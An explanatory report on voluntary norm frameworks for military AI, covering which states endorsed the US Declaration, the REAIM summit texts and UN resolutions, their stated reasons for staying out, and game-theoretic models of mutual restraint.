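# Cooperation on military AI with states that have not endorsed the norm frameworks

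## What norms on military AI exist, and who has endorsed them?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as picking out a tank in a satellite image or recommending a target to an officer. No treaty covers military AI as a whole. Governments have instead written voluntary texts: a declaration that the United States launched in 2023, three documents from a series of international summits between 2023 and 2026, and a resolution that the United Nations General Assembly has taken up every year since 2024. Russia has supported none of them. China endorsed only the first summit document, and the United States endorsed only the first two.

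### What military AI covers

The best-known form of military AI is the autonomous weapon, which can select and attack a target after activation without further human action. Militaries also already rely on AI to analyse intelligence, identify possible targets, coordinate logistics, monitor cyber threats and support battlefield decisions, according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026). Intelligence analysis includes tasks such as searching hours of drone video for the few seconds that matter. In cyber operations, AI can watch a network for intruders or look for flaws in an opponent's software. Decision-support software analyses information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. For example, a program might rank fifty buildings as possible targets and leave an officer to approve or reject each one.

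Military AI can include systems used far from the battlefield. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the US-led declaration of the same name, Steene and Jenks (2023) count payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion among "military AI capabilities". Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration. The voluntary texts are therefore broader than the separate UN talks, which cover autonomous weapons. The News reported in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) that governments at those talks agreed in November 2026 to work towards an accord by 2028.

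### Stability, escalation and ways to limit them

Much of the worry about military AI concerns states that have nuclear weapons. Strategic stability means that such rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. For example, if each side knows that the other's missile submarines would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate, neither gains much by attacking first. A technology that made submarines easy to find would weaken that stability, even if nobody ever used it to attack.

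Escalation can also happen when neither side wants it. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. Suppose an air force bombs a radar station to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that the radar also feeds the enemy's warning system for nuclear attack. The enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Better knowledge of the enemy's systems might have prevented the bombing. Accidental escalation begins with an event that no authority ordered, such as a software fault that makes an uncrewed boat fire on a foreign patrol vessel. Better testing could prevent such faults.

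States have long managed such dangers in two ways, through confidence-building measures and arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could reach each other quickly. Arms control limits the weapons themselves or their use, usually with some way to check compliance. Under the 2010 New START treaty, for example, the United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and could inspect the other's bases.

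A norm framework is a published set of principles on military AI that states are free to endorse. Unlike an arms control treaty, it is not binding. Endorsement is a government's public statement that it supports the framework. A non-endorsing state is one that has not endorsed the particular framework under discussion, though it may have endorsed another. China, for example, endorsed the 2023 summit document but not the 2026 one.

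### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States released its declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. On 1 November that year, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, and Steene and Jenks noted that more had done so within days. Britain and France endorsed it early. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains ten measures, lettered A to J. Most concern how an armed force runs its own programmes. Endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law (B), have senior officials oversee the systems with the gravest consequences (C) and reduce unintended bias (D). They should give each system an explicit purpose (H), test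 it throughout its life (I) and keep its methods and data open to audit by their own defence staff (F). More generally, armed forces should adopt the principles (A), and the people involved should exercise appropriate care (E).

Under Measure G, states should train personnel to understand a system's limits well enough to judge its output for themselves, because people who work with a machine tend to trust it too much and agree with its recommendations by reflex (automation bias). Under Measure J, the most relevant to the dangers of escalation, states should build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket whose automatic monitoring can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

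Much of this was already American policy. The measure on bias comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the senior oversight in measure C resembles the reviews that a Pentagon directive requires before autonomous weapons are developed and again before they are fielded. For the United States, endorsing the Declaration largely meant promising to keep following its own rules. It was a bigger step for other governments, which had to measure their programmes against another country's practice.

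The Declaration does not ban any weapon, and its American sponsors presented it as preserving each state's right to self-defence and its freedom to develop military AI. It also does not set a fixed degree of human control (the general idea that people, not machines, decide on the use of force). It places the use of AI in military operations within "a responsible human chain of command and control", but does not specify how much any one person in that chain must know or decide.

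### The three summit documents

The summit in The Hague was also the first on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The resulting Call to Action was modest. It invited states to develop their own national strategies and principles, and Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, later said that the first summit had been more about creating a shared understanding. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, puts the number of endorsers at more than 50, while DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) puts it at about 60. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, but they have not both endorsed any REAIM document since.

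The more detailed Blueprint for Action followed in Seoul in September 2024. Its endorsers agreed that military uses of AI should be ethical and "human-centric", and that people should remain involved in developing, deploying and using such systems, with measures to preserve human judgement and control over the use of force. It also covers risk assessments and the danger that terrorist groups and others might use AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France. About 30 governments that had sent representatives, including China's, did not. Russia did not have the option, because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

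The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced the Pathways to Action. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and personnel training. States would also share information about their national oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security", according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

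In September 2025 an expert commission attached to the summits made five core recommendations. RSIS finds only two of them in the Pathways to Action: that responsible use should rest on ethical principles and international law, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. The drafters left out the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Of these, the permanent dialogue would have come closest to a confidence-building measure, because it would have given governments a regular place to explain what they were doing.

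Of the 85 states at the 2026 summit, 35 had endorsed its declaration by the close, or about two in five. In Seoul, roughly two-thirds of the governments represented had backed the Blueprint. RSIS counted 40 endorsers of the 2026 text later in February, and by July Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. These include three nuclear-armed states, France, Britain and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Poland and the three Baltic states, which belong to NATO and border Russia, are also missing, so the absentees are not only great powers and their rivals.

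Kenya, which endorsed the 2026 text, will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) describes a meeting about practical implementation, including building national capabilities and institutions. That focus would fit RSIS's argument, made after A Coruña, that another summit should move away from outcome documents. If the Nairobi summit produces no such document, the 2026 list of endorsers may remain the latest measure of support for some time.

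### The UN resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea have also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and Russia needs no invitation. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which also includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law, including the UN Charter and humanitarian law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It encourages governments to address dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and requests that the Secretary-General collect and report on their views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New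 Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* records that the Secretary-General's 2025 report was the first on military AI by any holder of the office. That year's resolution, which set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, passed the full General Assembly on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use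 of AI*. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which drew far more opposition.

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The United States had not softened its position. In that October's debate, its delegation said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss the matter, according to PressAfrik.

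Support in the committee grew by six votes in two years, from 165 to 171. The total of 167 in between comes from the full Assembly, so it is not directly comparable. The more telling change is that the United States switched sides.

### Where eight military powers stand

The UN's vote summaries list only the states that voted against a resolution or abstained. About 20 of the 193 members did not vote in 2024 and 16 did not in 2025, so several positions below can be described only as "for or absent".

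| State | Political Declaration (2023) | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) | UN vote, 2024 | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed (sponsor) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | For | Against |
| China | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | For or absent | For or absent |
| Russia | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed (not invited) | Not endorsed | Against | Against |
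| India | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | For or absent | For or absent |
| Israel | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not endorsed | For or absent | Against |
| Pakistan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Endorsed | For or absent | For or absent |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | For or absent | For or absent |
| France | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | For or absent | For or absent |

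The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents, while China endorsed the first, in 2023, but not the second, the Blueprint. Neither country endorsed the third, the Pathways to Action, in 2026. RSIS and DW both record China's 2023 endorsement, although the Reuters report from A Coruña gives the impression that China had endorsed neither earlier text.

China has endorsed no document from the REAIM summits since 2023, but it neither opposed the UN General Assembly resolution nor abstained in 2024 or 2025. India's record is similar. Russia is the only one of the eight to have opposed the resolution in both years, and the only one that has not been free to join every summit. Calling all of these governments "outside the norms" would hide these differences, and their reasons for not endorsing the frameworks also differ.

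### What endorsement obliges a state to do

The Declaration does not add to or change the legal obligations of the states that endorse it, as Steene and Jenks stress, and the REAIM documents are also non-binding. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Voting for one is also a weaker signal than endorsing the Declaration or a REAIM document, because much of what the resolutions do is arrange reports and meetings.

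Declining to endorse a framework does not exempt a state from any existing law. The fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict, such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, are customary international law and bind every state. A Russian or Chinese commander who uses AI to choose targets therefore has the same basic legal duties as a French one.

States that endorse the Declaration make a political commitment to implement its ten measures, state that commitment publicly, release "appropriate information" about implementation and keep discussing the subject with one another. The United States planned to start a regular dialogue among endorsing states in early 2024. Non-endorsing states are not part of that dialogue, although endorsers also commit to promoting the measures to the rest of the world.

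The wording leaves each government wide discretion. Six of the ten measures use some form of the word "appropriate", and each state decides for itself what is appropriate. The text provides for no inspections, common reporting format or penalties. Even the transparency measure covers only what a country's own defence staff can audit, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that it gives outsiders no such access. A rival would therefore find it hard to tell whether an endorser had carried out all ten measures or none.

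None of the ten measures requires a government to contact another one, either. A state could follow them all and still not warn its neighbour when one of its systems malfunctioned near the border. The information sharing on oversight in the Pathways to Action comes closer to a confidence-building measure, but it covers how a state supervises its systems in general, and the national security exception lets each endorser decide how much to reveal.

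## Why have China, Russia, the United States and India stayed outside?

A government gives up very little by endorsing one of these frameworks, so a refusal needs explaining. China says it wants the UN to write rules on military AI. Russia says existing law is enough. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, especially through the UN. India supports the UN's work on the subject but objects to some of its wording, and has said much less about the summits. Few of these objections concern the military practices the frameworks recommend.

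### China

China set out its position before any of the frameworks existed. In December 2021 it submitted a paper to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This UN treaty restricts arms such as landmines, and governments also discuss autonomous weapons under it. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper the country's first proposal on regulating military AI.

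The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries to develop and use military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". It says that weapons must stay under human control, that people must be able to suspend them at any time, and that humans bear final responsibility. It also says that operators need training and that states should not rush into using technologies that could have serious consequences. The US-led Declaration of 2023 repeats much of this, including the calls for training and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

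The differences are mostly about power between states. China's paper says countries, "especially major countries", should not seek absolute military advantage, and that military AI must never be used to start a war or pursue hegemony. It asks developed countries to help developing ones and objects to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which presumably means export controls. It also calls for a universal international regime, which is more than the Declaration or any of the summit documents proposes.

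China repeated most of these points in A Coruña in February 2026. According to the official readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, said that weapons must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role. He said China would stay out of an arms race and be open about its policy, but would continue "intelligentization", its term for building AI into its armed forces. The readout gives no reason why China declined to join the summit's declaration.

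The reasons usually attributed to Beijing come from an article by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin argues that China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use" and that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of early movers. Jin adds that China is catching up in military AI and wants room to develop its own systems. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so the article may well be close to official thinking, but it is not a government statement.

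The worry about early movers is that they could use shared rules to keep their lead. Suppose the leading country fields an AI targeting system and then persuades everyone to accept demanding tests before fielding one. The rule is the same for all, but rivals must pass the tests before they can catch up with a system already in service. Chinese officials see much at stake. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

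The objection to "responsible use" is harder to accept as stated, because China uses the word itself. When it published the 2021 paper, its foreign ministry spokesman urged all countries to use military AI "responsibly", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). If Jin is right, the disagreement is probably about who decides what counts as responsible.

China's preference for the UN fits that reading. AsiaOne reports that Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risks of miscalculation and escalation. Shen also said that weapons should remain under human control. At the Security Council that September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked the "digital hegemony" of certain major powers and their technology cliques, according to dpa-AFX's *China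 Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains the thinking behind both speeches in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025). According to Jiang, Beijing believes that the unilateralism of particular countries, rather than the technology, makes the world more dangerous. For a government with this view, a framework about testing and training misses the main problem, because the strongest military could follow every measure and still keep its lead.

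American analysts have been more sceptical of China's motives. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) called China's policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous and said it left Beijing free to field them once the technology matured. Stokes also found little transparency about China's military modernisation. That fits poorly with the promise of openness in A Coruña, although the promise covered policy, not capabilities.

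### Russia

Russia has given the most detailed explanation. Its diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025 that there were no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and provides for a legal review of new weapons. He added that weapons with AI can be more accurate than human operators, so restricting them could lead to more deaths. Russia accepts human control as an important limit, but it wants each state to choose the form of that control and says that direct control should not be the only option.

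Much of the speech was about where governments should discuss military AI. Russia considers the expert group on autonomous weapons under the CCW the best forum and would also accept the UN Disarmament Commission. Both work by consensus, so Russia could block any result. Vorontsov accused the organisers of "summits" of settling standards in a narrow circle and then presenting them to everyone else for approval. Russia has some grounds for complaint because the hosts in Seoul did not invite it. But the claim that the "overwhelming majority" of UN members had no part in these talks is exaggerated, since about 90 governments, nearly half the membership, sent representatives to Seoul.

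Russia explained its vote against the UN resolution on military AI ten days later, on 6 November 2025. According to the automatically generated record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the concept of responsible use. Russia said terms such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" did not exist in humanitarian law. It also complained that the resolution exaggerated the risks of AI, brought in human rights law and gave a role to campaigners and companies. It argued that the planned exchange of views in Geneva would duplicate what the Disarmament Commission could do at no extra cost.

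The committee voted on many paragraphs separately, and Russia's announced votes give some idea of how much each objection mattered. Russia said it would oppose the paragraphs on responsible use, the role of outside groups and the Geneva exchange. It would only abstain on the paragraphs it linked to human rights law and to the summits. It planned to oppose one of the paragraphs it criticised for dwelling on risk and abstain on two others, one of which passed by 150 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Russia evidently objected less to the discussion of risk than to the Western vocabulary and the new meeting.

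Russia has not been much more cooperative in the CCW, the forum it prefers. On the opening day of the CCW review conference in November 2026, it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Klare reports that Russia's representative at the Geneva exchange in June was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Russia had already voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and rejected both a treaty and a moratorium, according to UN Press' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Moving the discussion to the CCW would remove one of Russia's objections but probably not change its position.

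The war in Ukraine is another obvious reason, although Russia did not mention it in either of its 2025 statements. A government fighting a long war in which AI-assisted weapons are already in use has little wish to accept new limits or show outsiders how its systems work.

Russia accepts voluntary steps outside military AI. Vorontsov recalled that Russia had proposed the UN's global directory of contacts for cyber incidents, where governments name officials for others to contact after a computer attack. Russia also sponsored a resolution on AI that a General Assembly committee adopted in November 2026, but it expressly excludes military use, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*.

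### The United States

The United States has changed its position more than any other country. It wrote the Political Declaration in 2023 and declined to endorse the summit text three years later. Most of its stated reasons concern the UN. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (October 2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive and described the country as the "gold standard" for responsible military use. So the administration still supports the idea of responsible use but objects to others supervising it.

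The US delegation was blunter when it voted against the military AI resolution that November. It said the text risked starting a global regime with centralised control over AI and over American "war fighters", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution would not have created such a regime. Its main new element was a three-day meeting, but the US feared where such meetings might lead. The delegation also rejected any reference to human rights law, but said it welcomed talks outside the UN with other nations, according to UN Transcripts.

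The United States has maintained this position since. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 states supported. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, refused to cede authority to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence, AP (2026) reported. The United States stayed away from the Geneva exchange in June. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX reported. In October the US delegation again objected to the UN as a forum and referred to "superintelligence" in the military domain, PressAfrik reports. The administration has officially used that term for all AI since September 2026, so the remark covered all military AI, not just some future system.

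These reasons do not fully explain why the United States did not endorse the document at A Coruña. The summits are not UN meetings, their documents are not binding, and the United States had endorsed the documents from the first two. Three months before A Coruña, it had said that it welcomed talks outside the UN. Its complaint about "other global bodies" might apply to a summit, but voluntary principles do not give any body control.

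Analysts point to tensions between the United States and Europe. RSIS mentions European fears, in the weeks before the summit, that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, see the weak support for the 2026 text as a sign of a wider split, especially between the United States and Europe. These tensions would help explain why the United States declined a text much like those it had accepted before.

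In Beijing Daily, Jin also argues that the United States refused because it fears rules would slow deployment and erode its lead, wants to avoid transparency, and does not want to write standards with China. A Chinese newspaper has an incentive to portray American motives unfavorably, but parts of this explanation match what American officials say openly about stifled innovation and authoritarian influence. The claim about transparency is less well supported, since the summit text already let states withhold anything sensitive.

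It is unclear whether the United States still stands by the 2023 Declaration, though there is no sign of a formal withdrawal. When the US delegation defended its record in November 2025, it cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, but not the Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn write of the training and assistance "previously done" under the Declaration and suggest that the summits could take over some of it, which implies that the work has at least slowed. Most likely, the United States still formally endorses the Declaration but no longer conducts the diplomacy to support it. This may make little difference to American forces as long as the Pentagon keeps its own rules, but the other endorsers have lost an active sponsor.

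The United States still takes part in the CCW, although that is a UN convention. At the November 2026 conference it proposed a five-year plan to draft non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons, IBTimes UK reports. The Biden administration also wanted the CCW's expert group to remain the main forum for the subject, so this preference has survived the change of government.

### India and Israel

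India has endorsed none of the summit documents, but in November 2025 it voted in committee for the UN resolution that Russia and the United States opposed. It abstained on two paragraphs because they mentioned human rights law. Its delegate said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India does not accept human rights obligations there, including for military AI.

India does not seem to object to the idea of responsible military AI. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament, told the First Committee that India had taken a constructive part in the Geneva exchange and had built its own framework for judging AI in defence, based on reliability, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). A few days earlier another Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, had told the committee that humans should make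 any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

Neither speech explained why India had not endorsed the 2026 summit text, so its reasons have to be inferred. One clue is Sehrawat's statement that rules on conventional weapons work best when they balance humanitarian concerns with military needs. She also praised a landmine protocol that allows for countries with long borders. India had made the same argument in 2023, when it abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It has disputed borders with Pakistan and China, and may see even a voluntary text as the first step towards a rule that it could not safely accept.

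Rivalry with Pakistan may be part of why India has stayed outside, but it does not explain much alone. Pakistan endorsed the 2026 text, so India cannot argue that it would be accepting principles that Pakistan refuses, although China did refuse them. Pakistan's endorsement also gives India little assurance, because nobody checks whether states keep to the principles. The rivalry could make India wary of any limit on its forces, but it gives India no special reason to reject this document. Tewari said that India's military capabilities reflected its regional security situation and not hostility to any one nation.

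India may also be growing more flexible. In 2023 it was one of five states to vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons. When the General Assembly called for negotiations on such weapons in October 2026, the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). This time India did not vote against the resolution with Russia, though it may only have abstained.

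Israel has moved in the opposite direction, from abstaining on autonomous weapons in 2023 to voting no in 2026. In 2025 it also opposed both UN resolutions on military AI. Its reasons have to be inferred mainly from these votes, but it has used AI-assisted weapons in Gaza and probably wants to keep its freedom of action in war. Yet in 2025 it warmly praised the work of the UN's cyber security group, partly because the group had decided everything by consensus.

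### Which objections leave room for cooperation?

The reasons fall into six kinds, and several governments have more than one. Some would disappear if the same ideas appeared in a different document or came from a different meeting, but others would apply to almost any agreement.

| Reason for refusing | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Stated by Russia; inferred for China | The same ideas in a text that the state helps to write |
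| Which forum | Stated by China, Russia and the United States | Direct talks, or a forum that both sides accept |
| What it says | Stated by Russia, India and the United States | A shorter text without the disputed terms |
| Fear of transparency | Inferred for the United States and China | Steps that reveal little, such as a warning after an accident |
| Fear of falling behind or losing a lead | Inferred for China; partly stated by the United States | Measures that do not slow development |
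| A war under way | Inferred for Russia and Israel | Little on weapons in use; perhaps contacts to avoid clashes with other states |

Objections to the forum are hard to meet because the states prefer different ones. China wants the UN, while the United States prefers almost any forum outside it, though it accepts the CCW. Russia wants the CCW or the Disarmament Commission and dislikes the summits. These preferences overlap at the CCW, but it deals mainly with autonomous weapons, and many of the worries about escalation concern warning systems, cyber operations and software that advises commanders. Vorontsov maintains that the CCW's expert group already discusses military AI more broadly. Even so, direct talks between two rivals may be simpler than finding a forum that suits all four.

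Russia, India and the United States all reject or question the UN resolution's references to human rights law. A text that mentioned only humanitarian law would remove that dispute and still cover the conduct of hostilities. It would also disappoint states that want the wider protection of human rights law, so the original sponsors might lose some support at home and abroad. Two rival states drafting a text on accidents would not need to mention human rights law.

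Fear of falling behind is harder to address, because redrafting cannot remove it. It is strongest as a reason to reject limits on weapons. Confidence-building measures set no such limits, so a government that wants to lead in military AI can still want a way to report an accident. Secrecy need not rule out these measures either, since a state may refuse to disclose how a drone chooses its route but be quite willing to tell a neighbour that the drone has strayed.

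Cyber security, which is also secretive and competitive, offers a recent precedent. On the same morning in November 2025 that the First Committee voted on military AI, it endorsed a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security without a vote. Russia had championed the talks that led to the mechanism, and the United States said it was pleased to join the consensus, although it complained about costs and references to gender and development goals. The UN setting and Russia's leading role did not stop Washington from agreeing. The mechanism builds on work such as the directory of contacts and does not limit anyone's cyber weapons.

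The mechanism has been harder to run than to create. PressAfrik reported that by October 2026 Ukraine was accusing Russia of trying to control it from outside, and that France was criticising a Russian proposal for a binding treaty. The precedent supports modest hopes for practical contacts between rivals, but gives no reason to expect those contacts to stay free of politics.

ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. This is a small sign of shared interest in military AI. The funding commits none of them to a rule, but it suggests that American and Russian hostility to UN resolutions does not extend to everything the UN does on the subject.

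### Is the real objection to the authors?

If these governments object mainly to who wrote the frameworks, a new author could win them over with little change to the substance. China's record gives this idea some support. Its 2021 paper overlaps heavily with the US-led Declaration, which China has never endorsed. In November 2024, two months after China declined the Seoul Blueprint, China and the United States agreed, in a statement China had helped to write, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

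Who drafts a text does not seem to decide whether these states support it. The Netherlands and South Korea are behind both the summits and the UN resolutions, yet three of the four states have supported some of these texts and not others. India voted for the 2025 resolution but has endorsed none of the summit documents. China endorsed the first summit document and declined the next two. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor a year later. The two resolutions had the same sponsors and fairly similar content, and the main change was that a new administration had taken office in Washington. Only Russia has refused everything from these sponsors, and only Russia openly complains of a Western approach.

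Countries with quite different interests have criticised the phrase "responsible use", and their criticism is not just an excuse for disliking the West. Mexico voted for the 2025 resolution but objected that states had never agreed what the phrase means and that the sponsors seemed to be deciding for everyone. It also wanted stronger language on human control, so it is unlikely to have been protecting a weapons programme. Iran called the phrase ambiguous and selective, and Belarus complained that the resolution did not define its key concepts.

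Authorship therefore seems to be part of the reason China and Russia have stayed outside, but a poor explanation for India and the United States. A new author would probably not be enough to bring in Russia, because it opposes binding rules whoever proposes them. Joint drafting has the best chance of making a difference with China. The Nairobi summit in April 2027 could partly test this, if it produces a document. Kenya is neither a Western state nor a leading military power, so if China endorsed a text there much like the one it declined in Spain, that would be good evidence that authorship had mattered.

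## Can a norm make rivals safer when the strongest militaries have not accepted it?

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, he meant that they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. If he is right, a norm framework can do little for rivals, because each side gains by automating regardless of what the other does. The outlook is better if rivals are in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. Experience with other weapons suggests that norms influence some states that never accepted them, but have the least influence when a state feels threatened.

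### Two games

Suppose two rival states have systems that can detect an attack and launch a response. Each must either keep an officer who has to approve the response (restrain) or let the system respond on its own (automate). The officer delays the response, perhaps by several minutes, but may recognise a false alarm. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with state A's number first.

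| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A restrains, B automates | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A automates, B restrains | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both automate | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by automating. Automating is better by one point either way, so A would automate even if it were certain that B would restrain. B's position is the same, so both automate and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had restrained.

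In the assurance game, each state's favourite outcome is for both to keep their officers, perhaps because a false alarm on either side could start a war that ruins both. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the chance that B restrains, restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and automating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to restrain, A will automate, because automating is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4. Both states can therefore end up automating even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

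*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt to describe this problem. Hunters who work together will catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter may defect simply because he doubts the others, and saying so makes them doubt him. Jervis adds that states face a further difficulty because their leaders cannot bind their successors. American policy on the frameworks, for example, changed with the administration.

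### Which game are the rivals playing?

In the Beijing Daily article that Geopolitechs summarises, Jin, like Brekelmans, calls the problem a classic prisoner's dilemma, because each country fears that its adversaries will cheat or benefit from rules without following them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows countries down, one that does more of it alone becomes less secure, so they all do too little.

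That result depends on a formula that counts only relative capability and leaves out the harm that a country's own AI could do to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this harm in a model of two states that can either race to build AI far more capable than people or pause. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. If the states are almost level and do not think the catastrophe would be very bad, both race. If they think it would be bad enough, each would pause provided that the other did, which is an assurance game. If they think it would be even worse, each pauses whatever the other does. In other cases, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

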